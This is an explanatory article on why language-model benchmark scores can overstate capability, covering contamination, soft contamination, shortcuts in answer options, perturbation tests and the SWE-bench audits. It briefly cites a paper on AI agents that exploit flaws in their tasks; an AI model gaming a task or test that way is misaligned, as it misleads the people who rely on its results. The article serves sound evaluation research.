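# How benchmark scores can overstate what language models can do, and the case for more rigorous testing

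## From a test score to a claim about capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish benchmark scores with nearly every new release, and buyers, journalists and governments rely on those scores to judge what the models can do. Many researchers object that the scores overstate the models' capability, meaning what they can do across a whole class of tasks, not only on the questions of one test. Most of the dispute is about when a test score justifies a claim about the whole class.

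### What a model is and how it gets a score

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, using an algorithm that slightly adjusts the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting each next word or piece of a word. Further training favours helpful replies and correct solutions. The finished model answers a question by producing text piece by piece, with each piece depending on all that came before. Its abilities in subjects such as anatomy or contract law come from training, not from rules that someone wrote, so even its developers have to test it to find out what it can do.

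One of the best-known benchmarks is Massive Multitask Language Understanding, or MMLU. It has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, including anatomy, law and world history, according to Ananya in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*. Researchers call each question or task in a benchmark an item. A script sends the model one item at a time, with instructions on how to answer, then finds the chosen letter in the model's reply and compares it with the answer key. A match earns one point and anything else earns nothing. Accuracy is the number of points divided by the number of items. When the answers are numbers or short phrases, the comparison is harder because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "0.5" and "1/2", and testers often use a second language model to do the marking.

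### Four conclusions people draw from 88%

In an invented example, a company announces that its new model scored 88% on LegalReason, a benchmark of 500 exam questions with four options each. The model's answer matched the key on 440 questions.

The most cautious conclusion is that the model can reliably answer 440 of these particular questions, but even that may be slightly too high because of guessing. A model that could reliably answer 420 and picked at random on the other 80 would get about 20 of those right and also score 440. Marking errors can push the score in either direction, since the key may contain a wrong answer, or the script may miss a right one because the model wrote the option out in words.

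People next assume that the model would do about as well on similar questions. This is partly justified. If the 500 items were a random sample from a large pool, the model's accuracy on the whole pool would very probably lie between 85% and 91%. But this calculation assumes that the model has not seen the items before. Contamination, the presence of test items or close equivalents in a model's training data, breaks that assumption, because the model can then reproduce answers it could not have worked out. In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, Mitchell (2023) reported, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-4 did much better on coding problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, than on later ones. One precaution is a held-out test, whose items the testers keep private so that developers cannot train models on them.

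A model may also answer one wording of a question correctly and fail on another. Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, took an exam question on which a business professor had given ChatGPT an A+, asked about the same concept in different words, and got an incoherent reply. Models have improved a great deal on this since 2023, but the weakness remains. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 deliberately easy prompts, some with pictures, grouped in families of four close variants. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but they got every variant in a family right only 85.8% of the time on average. Random errors would explain much of that drop, since a model that erred at random on 3% of questions would get all four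 variants right about 89% of the time. The result therefore fits occasional errors, mostly in reading images, better than it fits models that have learned only one wording.

The company in the example named its set of five hundred questions LegalReason, and readers conclude that the model can reason about law. Psychologists use the term "construct" for the general trait or capability that a test's designers want to measure, such as legal or mathematical reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures its intended construct. Reliability is only the consistency of the readings, so a bathroom scale can be reliable without being a test of fitness. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, told Eisenstein in 2023, in *A test of artificial intelligence*, that reliable AI tests are easy to make but valid ones are very hard.

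Construct validity can fail because of a shortcut, a pattern in the items that yields correct answers without the capability being tested. Mitchell cites a reasoning benchmark in which answer choices containing the word "not" were more likely to be correct, so a system could score well by looking for that word. Construct validity can also fail because the items cover too little of the capability. Yanai Elazar of the Allen Institute for AI told Ananya that several benchmarks described as tests of common sense ask only which noun a pronoun refers to. Resolving some pronouns does take common sense, but common sense also includes knowing how other people will react and which of two quantities is larger, and a model's score on pronouns is weak evidence about either. Similarly, picking the best of four options on LegalReason leaves out most of what lawyers mean by legal reasoning, including building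 an argument without being given options.

The boldest conclusion to draw from a model's 88% on LegalReason is that it can do legal work. That conclusion depends on the benchmark's predictive validity, the degree to which a score predicts performance outside the test. A benchmark could measure legal reasoning perfectly and still predict little about a job that consists largely of finding the right file, asking the client what is missing and knowing when to stop. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. One employer's tasks are a narrow sample, and a model can fall short of that standard and still be very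 useful. But the result shows that even the best general scores available did not guarantee that a model could do these tasks as well as an employee is expected to.

Psychologists also distinguish performance, which is what a subject does on a test, from competence, the underlying capability. A pupil who has memorised the answer sheet can do well on an algebra test without being competent at algebra, and a pupil who is good at algebra may do badly if the exam is in a foreign language. Showing that a model's high score came from leaked questions therefore removes a reason to believe the model has the capability, but critics of benchmarks need a further test to show that it doesn't.

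### How the criticism reached the public in 2023

Specialists had long had these worries, but GPT-4 brought them to public attention. OpenAI announced the model with a long list of good scores on human exams, including the bar exam, and some scientists drew large conclusions. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published a paper reporting "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in GPT-4. In one trial, the model wrote code that drew a unicorn. The researchers scrambled the code and deleted the horn, and GPT-4 put the horn back in the right place. Bubeck told Eisenstein that this was undeniable evidence of reasoning.

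*Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023), published in MIT Technology Review, presents the opposing case. Natalie Shapira, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, said that current evaluation methods make language models seem more capable than they are. Lucy Cheke, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, accepted testing how well a system does a particular task but objected to making claims about general abilities from that one task. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind said that psychological tests for humans rest on many assumptions that may not hold for language models. Mitchell observed that people have given machines intelligence tests since the beginning of AI, but that a machine's result does not mean what the same result means for a person.

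Mitchell had also tried a variation on one of the Microsoft team's tests. The team had asked GPT-4 how to stack a laptop, a bottle, a nail, a book and nine eggs stably, and got a sensible plan. Mitchell asked the same about a toothpick, a bowl of pudding, a glass of water and a marshmallow, and GPT-4 proposed balancing the full glass on the marshmallow. One failure proves no more than one success, but together the two results are a fair argument for asking many versions of a question before announcing a conclusion.

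Heaven reported that a growing number of researchers wanted more rigorous and exhaustive testing, and that some wanted testers to stop scoring machines on human tests altogether. These are separate demands, since a person can accept one and reject the other.

A tester could meet the demand for rigour with a human exam by writing new bar-exam questions, keeping them private, putting each one in several wordings and checking the marking by hand. Someone who holds the second view would still object, because the exam is designed for people. People who do well on it tend to have many other abilities that it doesn't test, such as following a client's story or noticing that a contract has a page missing. Examiners can leave those abilities out because they know roughly what the people taking the exam are like. They don't know this about a language model, which might get the same mark without having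 any of those other abilities.

Cheke's remarks belong mostly with the demand for rigour, and Weidinger's with the objection to human tests. Shapira made both complaints. Mitchell is harder to place, since she doubted that human tests mean the same thing for machines but still compared GPT-4 with people on puzzles of her own. The objection to human tests has not faded as models improved. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call it an "ontological error" to read human-like traits into a model's results on human tests, because psychologists calibrated those tests to a particular human population. The International Conference on Machine Learning listed *Position* in its 2026 programme. The paper's argument is a little softer than its subtitle, which is a call for researchers to stop using such tests. It warns against applying them to non-human subjects "without empirical validation",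 so a given test could still prove usable if somebody validated it. Read that way, the objection to human tests comes much closer to the demand for rigour, because it calls for validation that testers of humans finished long ago and testers of models have mostly skipped.

The standard retort in 2023 was that critics were moving the goalposts by rejecting every test of intelligence that a machine passed. Mitchell answered that sometimes the test really had been bad. People once thought that a computer would need human-level intelligence to beat a chess grandmaster, but machines did it by brute calculation, which showed that such intelligence wasn't necessary. Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard University, had some sympathy with the complaint about goalposts, but he told Heaven that critics face a difficulty too. By the time careful work has shown that a system lacks a claimed behaviour,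 people are making the same claim about a newer system.

### The rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Ullman's difficulty has grown because newer systems have often turned out to have abilities that older ones lacked. By early 2025 the leading models scored above 90% on MMLU. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when leading models score too high for it to separate them. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) responded with a much harder test, *Humanity's Last Exam*. Nearly 1,000 specialists, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, contributed questions in more than a hundred subjects. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. Every question first went to several leading models, and human reviewers saw it only if the models failed. The team logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed.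 After human review, the team released a public set of 2,500 questions and kept a private set to detect models that had merely been fitted to the public one.

The best score on the full public set in that paper was 8.0%, by OpenAI's o1. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 53% in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, a record at the time, even though it refused to answer 9% of the questions. When testers count refusals as wrong answers, the score understates what the model can do. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

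The climb looks steeper than it was for two reasons. The starting point was low partly by design, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge, because they had removed the questions that models could answer at the time. The 74.2% is also a score with tools, meaning that the model could use other software while it worked, whereas the 2025 models had only a prompt. Separately, the questions have been public since early 2025, so there have been nearly two years in which contamination could occur.

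Even so, leaked answers alone cannot explain these models' progress. Anthropic reports that the model behind Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics, which had no answer key to memorise. People still dispute how much can be inferred from a given score. Before any model had come near a high score on this exam, its makers, Phan and colleagues, wrote that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could carry out research on its own.

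## Test questions that were in the training data

MMLU's questions have been on the internet for about six years, much longer than those of Humanity's Last Exam. Training data taken from the internet may well include them, and how much this raises a model's score depends on exactly what the data contains.

Suppose a benchmark item asks how long two pumps need to fill a tank together. The training data may contain an exact copy, perhaps with the answer, because somebody posted the benchmark online. Or the data may contain an equivalent problem, such as one about two painters and a fence, that can be solved in the same way. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call such equivalents "soft contamination". The developers may also have trained the model on thousands of practice problems in the benchmark's format, none of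 which matches a test item. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" and don't regard it as cheating.

For exact copies, simple arithmetic gives the size of the effect. Let c be the share of items that the model saw in training, p its accuracy on unseen items and q its accuracy on seen ones. Then:

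observed score = (1 − c)p + cq

If a model saw a fifth of the items in training (c = 0.2) and correctly answers 60% of unseen items (p = 0.60) and 95% of seen ones (q = 0.95), its observed score is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.67, seven points higher than it would be without the leak. In general, a leak adds c(q − p), so the same leak adds only one point for a model that gets 90% of unseen items right. Leaks therefore raise the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it is.

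Outsiders can seldom use the formula, because it requires knowing which items are clean and most companies keep their training data secret. It also assumes that seeing some items doesn't help a model with the others, which is often false for equivalents and practice problems.

### How testers look for leaks

One method is to compare a model's results on older and newer problems, as in a test of GPT-4's coding that Mitchell reported. In 2023 the engineer Horace He gave the model easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. The contrast is striking even with so few problems, but newer problems may be harder, and a problem that is new to one website may have an old equivalent on another.

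Testers can also check for memorised answers by writing a second version of a benchmark, with new questions of the same style and difficulty. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths word problems. Some models scored as much as 8 points lower on the new version, called GSM1k, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. This method can't detect practice that raises the score on both versions.

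A more direct approach is to give the model part of a test question and ask for the rest. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Deng and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Claude filled in missing parts of test questions with improbably high accuracy. A model that can recite an obscure question has almost certainly seen it, but failure to recite a question doesn't rule out that the model learned from it or from a paraphrase.

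Developers can search their training data for test items and delete what they find. The traditional filter looks for long strings of identical text. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on AI agents that exploit flaws in their tasks, points out that paraphrases pass through this filter. A tester without the training data can add a control benchmark, a different test of the same capability. If training raises the score on the target benchmark but not on the control, the model has probably learned something specific to the target. A flat score on the control means little if the control also contains questions from the training data, or if it is too easy or too hard for the model.

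### What practice adds

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect of practice on 56 models by comparing those from before November 2023 with those from after. Around that time, developers began mixing question-and-answer material into the main stage of training. With the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra practice, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

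Memorised items are unlikely to explain the newer models' original lead. The researchers also used two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Testers often run these without showing the model a list of options, and instead check which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. The newer models had no advantage in that format, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers presented the same items with lettered options, as MMLU does. Since the questions and answers were the same in both formats, the newer models' advantage was in handling lettered options.

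An MMLU score therefore reflects skill at multiple choice as well as knowledge of anatomy or law. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because a model that works through 600,000 maths problems may learn maths as well as the format of the test. If it does, it deserves its higher score. The newer models in the study had little advantage left once all the models had practised, but this doesn't show that practice is worthless.

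The authors compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The authors likewise recommend giving all models equal practice before comparing them. Outsiders can do this with models they can download and train, but seldom with the leading commercial ones.

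Those models are now old, but developers still build training material that resembles the tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks meant to improve models at long jobs on a computer's command line. Its developers compared every task with 3,251 test items, including those of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs. They looked for identical strings, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This check is much more thorough than a string filter and can catch a paraphrased test item, but it doesn't remove tasks that are merely of the same type as the test items, because the developers want models to practice on those.

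### A search for equivalents in Olmo 3

Counting the training examples that are equivalent to test items requires access to the training data, which the developers of Olmo 3 publish. Spiesberger and colleagues searched a random 1% of the text from the model's main training stage and all the data from later stages, about 260 gigabytes. They converted every passage and every test item into a list of numbers, using a program that gives similar numbers to texts with similar content. For each item, they took up to 100 close matches from each of five datasets. They then used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to classify whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test item. They checked 190 of these classifications by hand and found that Gemini had missed many true equivalents and wrongly accepted few pairs, so their counts are probably too low.

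Every item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, had at least one equivalent in the training data, as did 75.9% of a set of Codeforces problems. The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the exercises include common tasks such as flattening a nested list, which almost any large collection of code contains. The easier Codeforces problems were also more likely to have an equivalent. The researchers also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since corrected the error. Filters would have missed most of the equivalents. The researchers reproduced several published filters, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which together caught 10.9% of the pairs of test problems and equivalents for Codeforces and 0.6% for MBPP.

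To find out whether training on equivalents of test items raises scores, the researchers began with MuSR, a benchmark of long stories, such as murder mysteries, with questions that take several steps of reasoning. They wrote equivalents for half of its 250 items, had Claude Opus 4.5 produce worked answers, trained Olmo 3 further on these and tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the half for which the model had seen no equivalents, and reached almost the same level on the other half. Training on passages that merely resembled the items in content made almost no difference.

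Accuracy barely changed on the control, another set of mysteries called TrueDetective, rising from 28.3% to 29.8%. The researchers call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the gain spreads to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. The evidence that it doesn't spread to related benchmarks is weak, as they acknowledge, because random guessing on TrueDetective scores about 24%. Olmo 3 could have become noticeably better at mysteries and still have failed these. Some of the gain on MuSR may also come from imitating Claude's worked answers, since the researchers got larger gains with a better teacher model.

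The results on MBPP were different. Training on equivalents of half its items raised accuracy on the other half from 46.4% to 53.6%. It also raised accuracy on the control, a separate set of Python exercises called HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Training on exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the copied items but by only 2 points on the rest of MBPP, and the HumanEval score fell. Each of these scores has a standard error of three to four points. Even so, the results suggest that the model learned particular answers from exact copies, but got better at writing short Python functions from equivalents. The gain from equivalents is hard to dismiss as inflation because it carried over to a different benchmark.

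On ZebraLogic, equivalents hardly helped, and one heavily altered set lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. The effect evidently depends on the benchmark.

In a further experiment with a more realistic dose, the researchers trained two versions of each of three small models. One version saw 10,000 ordinary examples. The other saw the same examples with 500 replaced by MuSR equivalents, four for each item in one half of the benchmark. After ten passes through the data, the models that had seen equivalents scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than those trained on clean data. Part of the difference for Olmo 3 arose because the clean version got worse between the fifth pass and the tenth. The researchers based the dose on the estimated rate for MBPP, because their search had found no MuSR equivalents in Olmo 3's data. The experiment therefore shows what such a dose can do to a small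 model, but not how much contamination raises real MuSR scores. The effect on the largest models is unknown.

The MuSR results also show why a newly written matching test can miss soft contamination. Accuracy rose equally on the items with equivalents in the training data and on those without, so a tester comparing the two would have found no gap and concluded that the model was not contaminated.

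### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The clearest evidence that test questions leaked into leading models' training data comes from programming. In SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, a model gets the code of a real project and a bug report, and has to fix the bug. Automatic tests hidden from the model then check the fix. The bugs come from 12 public Python projects, where human programmers have already fixed them.

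In 2024 OpenAI suspected that SWE-bench understated models' abilities because some of its tests rejected good fixes. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three developers assigned to each. A serious objection from any one of them excluded the task. OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench then chose 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably seen the tasks in training, because they came from public projects.

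SWE-bench Verified became a standard benchmark in announcements of new models. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, only 6 points higher than six months earlier, and OpenAI wanted to know why progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another, the bug report described one bug, but the tests checked for fixes to three.

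Those faults lower scores. They affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, whereas Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If all the faulty tasks were impossible, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score about 84%, so the best models had little room left to improve.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, while a further model checked that GPT-5 wasn't giving the answers away. From a fragment of one bug report, GPT-5.2 reproduced the human programmers' exact change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's identification number, reproduced details of both the bug report and the repair. These answers show that all three had seen some of the material. OpenAI didn't publish the number of tasks affected, so the value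 of c is unknown. The repairs in its examples are also only a few lines long, and *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, a study from the research group EleutherAI, found that longer solutions are exponentially harder for a model to memorise.

The faulty tests lower scores and the leaks raise them, but the two effects don't cancel out, because faulty tests give an advantage to contaminated models. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't mention, a model that has memorised the repair can pass easily, while one that has to work it out will almost certainly fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which accounted for about 6 points of its score. On one of them, its written reasoning included details from the project's release notes about a setting that the bug report didn't require.

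OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed". Epoch AI's own version also deletes the part of each project's history that came after the bug report, because a model could otherwise look up the human repair during the test.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. When it questioned models about that benchmark, it had found fewer and milder leaks, and no model had recited a complete repair. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too. The leading models' success rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken and withdrew its recommendation without naming a successor. In one example given by The Decoder, a technology news site, the task description specified one space while the hidden test required two.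 If 30% of the public tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether by guessing what the tests required, from memory or because some tests were too lax.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, concludes that nobody should publish a ranking of models without an audit trail. The trail would include checks for leaks, a list of unstated requirements that the tests assume, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would be especially useful because it would show how much a model's result depends on the doubtful tasks.

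### Whether leaks can explain the progress

Contamination on SWE-bench Verified is real, but it is a poor explanation for most of the 48-point rise from 33.2% to 80.9%. GPT-4o, which got the lower score, had probably been trained on the same public projects. Later models may have memorised more of them, but the 31 suspicious tasks suggest an effect of several points.

Models also do well on new tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 programming tasks that working engineers had written for the benchmark. The typical reference solution changes 471 lines, and 76 of the tasks remain private. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, although Pigott had selected the tasks because current models found them hard. The scoring gives partial credit, so these numbers aren't comparable with success rates on SWE-bench, and on 80 of the tasks no model earned full credit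 in all five attempts. But leaked answers can't explain these scores, or AI's solutions to open mathematical problems.

New tasks may still have older equivalents somewhere in a vast body of training data. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that this accounts for part of the rise in scores on reasoning tests, though they warn readers not to treat their work as a debunking. They also take seriously the objection that this may not matter, because models trained on all common tasks would be useful for those tasks even if they generalised only shallowly. A company that wants routine code has no reason to mind that the model was trained on similar code, but that training makes the score a less reliable guide to how the model will handle unfamiliar problems.

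Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks and found that private ones were about as saturated as public ones, which suggests that leaks are not the main reason benchmarks stop separating the leading models. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a number, R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 when the benchmark can no longer separate the leading models. Humanity's Last Exam had a gap of 11.4 points, an R of 1.23 and an index of 0.22, while MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, had a gap of 1 point, an R of 0.30 and an index of 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

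The authors reasonably advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone, but their result is weak evidence about contamination. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have detected only a very large difference. It also compared the benchmarks at a single point in time and did not track how fast each one saturated. And the index measures how closely the leading models' scores bunch together, which can happen because the models have all seen the answers, mastered the material or got stuck. For example, LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions to limit contamination, had an index of 0.99 although its best models scored only about 79%.

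Private tests can also leak. *BAITBENCH* notes that developers who run the same private test repeatedly can use the scores to fit a model to it without seeing any of the questions. A better way to check whether public scores are inflated would be to compare the same models on public and private questions from one benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam has private questions that make this possible.

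## Correct answers reached by shortcuts

Keeping a test private stops developers from training models on its questions, but it doesn't remove shortcuts, which also work on questions the model has never seen. If the longest option on a private test is usually right, a model that always picks it will still do well.

A model can take a shortcut by picking the option that the wording gives away. It may also write an answer because the answer is a common string of words, or follow the steps of a solution that appeared many times in its training data when the problem needs different steps.

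### Multiple-choice items without the question

A tester can remove the question to check whether the answer options alone give away the correct answer. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models only the answer options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer, by up to 33 points. The researchers found no evidence that memorised items alone explained this. The models could sometimes infer the question from the options, an impressive skill but not the one the benchmarks were meant to test.

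In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They then tested it on items it hadn't trained on.

| Benchmark | Accuracy by chance | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
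| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten, which should have made guessing harder, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options. Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by models are easier to tell from the right answer. TruthfulQA had already been revised once, after other researchers showed that picking the odd one out of four options often worked. The revision cut the wrong options to one, but the trained model still got 83%.

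These figures show that the options contain a giveaway, but not that ordinary models use it. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model also doesn't need the giveaway when it knows the answer, so the possible inflation shrinks as models improve. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers on a ten-option test. It would score 46% by guessing randomly on the rest, and about 65% by using a shortcut that works 41% of the time. A model that knows 80% of the answers would score 82% by guessing on the rest and about 88% with the same shortcut.

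Removing the answer options gives another estimate of how much models rely on shortcuts. On questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, accuracy fell by more than 20 points when models had to write their own answers, and the best model that Chandak and colleagues tested scored 60%. Shortcuts don't explain the whole drop, because options also let a model detect an error and try again when its result isn't listed, as people do in exams.

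Benchmark makers can easily check for giveaways. The protocol in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) includes a rule that ignores the question and picks whichever option was most often correct in the training set. It got 28.1% on 3,842 items, against 25.0% for chance, so that giveaway was small. Another check pairs each question with the options from a different question. A model that relies on the question should then fall to chance.

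### Rerunning a test with altered items

A perturbation test can detect a wider range of shortcuts. The tester writes a variant of each item, changing something that shouldn't matter to a solver who has the capability being tested, such as the names in a word problem. People then try both versions to check that the variant is no harder and still has exactly one right answer. The model answers both versions under the same conditions, and the tester compares the results item by item.

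Suppose a model gets 85 of 100 items right in the original version and 78 in the altered one. If it got 10 items right only in the original and 3 right only in the altered version, then it got 75 right both times and 12 wrong both times.

The total fell by seven points, with 10 losses and 3 gains among the 13 results that changed. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a drop. If the alteration made no difference, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. Thirteen tosses split 10–3 or more unevenly about 9% of the time, so the drop is suggestive but could easily be luck.

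The same totals could come from very different results. If the model lost 7 items and gained none, the probability of a split that uneven arising by chance would be under 2%, and the tester could be fairly confident that the alteration hurt. If it lost 22 and gained 15, the probability would be about one in three, but the model would have changed its result on 37 items, a sign that its performance is very unstable. The tester can also use the paired counts to decide which items to read. Some results change even when nobody alters anything, because models' output is partly random, so a careful tester runs the original version twice to see how many.

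*QMFOL* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems, includes versions of its problems with up to 20 irrelevant statements added. Some models solved problems they had failed without the extra statements, but more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

If the score drops by more than chance would explain, the original score depended partly on whatever the tester changed, so it is a poor estimate of how the model would do across the whole class of tasks. The drop doesn't reveal the cause, which might be memorised wording, a shortcut, trouble with an unfamiliar format, or a variant that is harder than the tester thought. It also doesn't show that the model lacks the capability, since the model in the example still got 78 items right. Even if the score holds steady, the model may still be using a shortcut that the change left in place, such as a clue in the answer options when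 only the names in the question were changed.

*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) collects many such drops, including changes of up to 25 points from reordering the answer options, and concludes that benchmark scores do not reliably indicate general capabilities. Much of that evidence comes from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, and newer tests have had mixed results.

### "None of the other answers"

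Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. On those 68, the number of correct answers fell from 63 to 57 for DeepSeek-R1, from 65 to 54 for o3-mini and from 55 to 29 for Llama-3.3-70B.

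The researchers argue that the medicine hadn't changed, so a model that reasoned through each case should have done as well as before. But in the original version a solver can pick the best option available, while in the altered one it has to reject every treatment or diagnosis listed and trust that a better one exists. The clinician checked that the new answers were correct, but nobody tested doctors on both versions, so some of the drop may have come from the new questions being harder. Still, it would be surprising if doctors lost nearly half of their correct answers this way, as Llama did. The models trained to reason step by step, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost far less.

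### Likely and unlikely answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested whether models do better when the right answer is a common string of words. Autoregression means producing text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. One task was to decode messages in rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, so a message's plausibility shouldn't affect accuracy. But both models decoded likely sentences more accurately than unlikely ones, and the probability of such a strong relationship arising by chance was below 1 in 10,000. The researchers also replaced one word of a likely sentence with an unlikely word to see which mistakes the models would make. A model biased toward likely sentences might decode "She licked the door" as "She locked the door".

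The same team repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to work through problems step by step. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, report that its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Older models had also done much worse on rare versions of a task than on common ones. That gap had nearly disappeared in o1, which scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters. A gap reappeared when the researchers made the sorting and cipher tasks harder.

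o1 is biased towards likely answers, but that doesn't mean it was only guessing at plausible sentences. Its 47% score on implausible sentences must come largely from applying the rule, because nobody can guess an implausible sentence from a cipher. People also tend to read a smudged word as the one they expect.

Some later models still do worse when familiar symbols are replaced. *A2RBench* (2026) tests models on 1,054 abstract reasoning tasks and replaces the usual symbols in some of them with others. Gemini 3 Pro scored 4.6 points lower with the replacements and GPT-5 scored 17.7 points lower, although the two had similar overall scores of about 40%.

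### School maths with new numbers

The best-known perturbation test of a benchmark is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test, and tested 25 models on them.

Gemma2-9B's accuracy differed by more than 12 points between its best and worst sets, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance would produce a spread of that size. If every question were equally hard, a model that averaged 80% would score about 18 points higher on the best of 50 such sets than on the worst. It is more telling that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than they typically did on the variants, though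 the drop was negligible for GPT-4o, the strongest general-purpose model of the time. The researchers suggested that some models had seen the original questions in training, and hypothesised that language models imitate solutions from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

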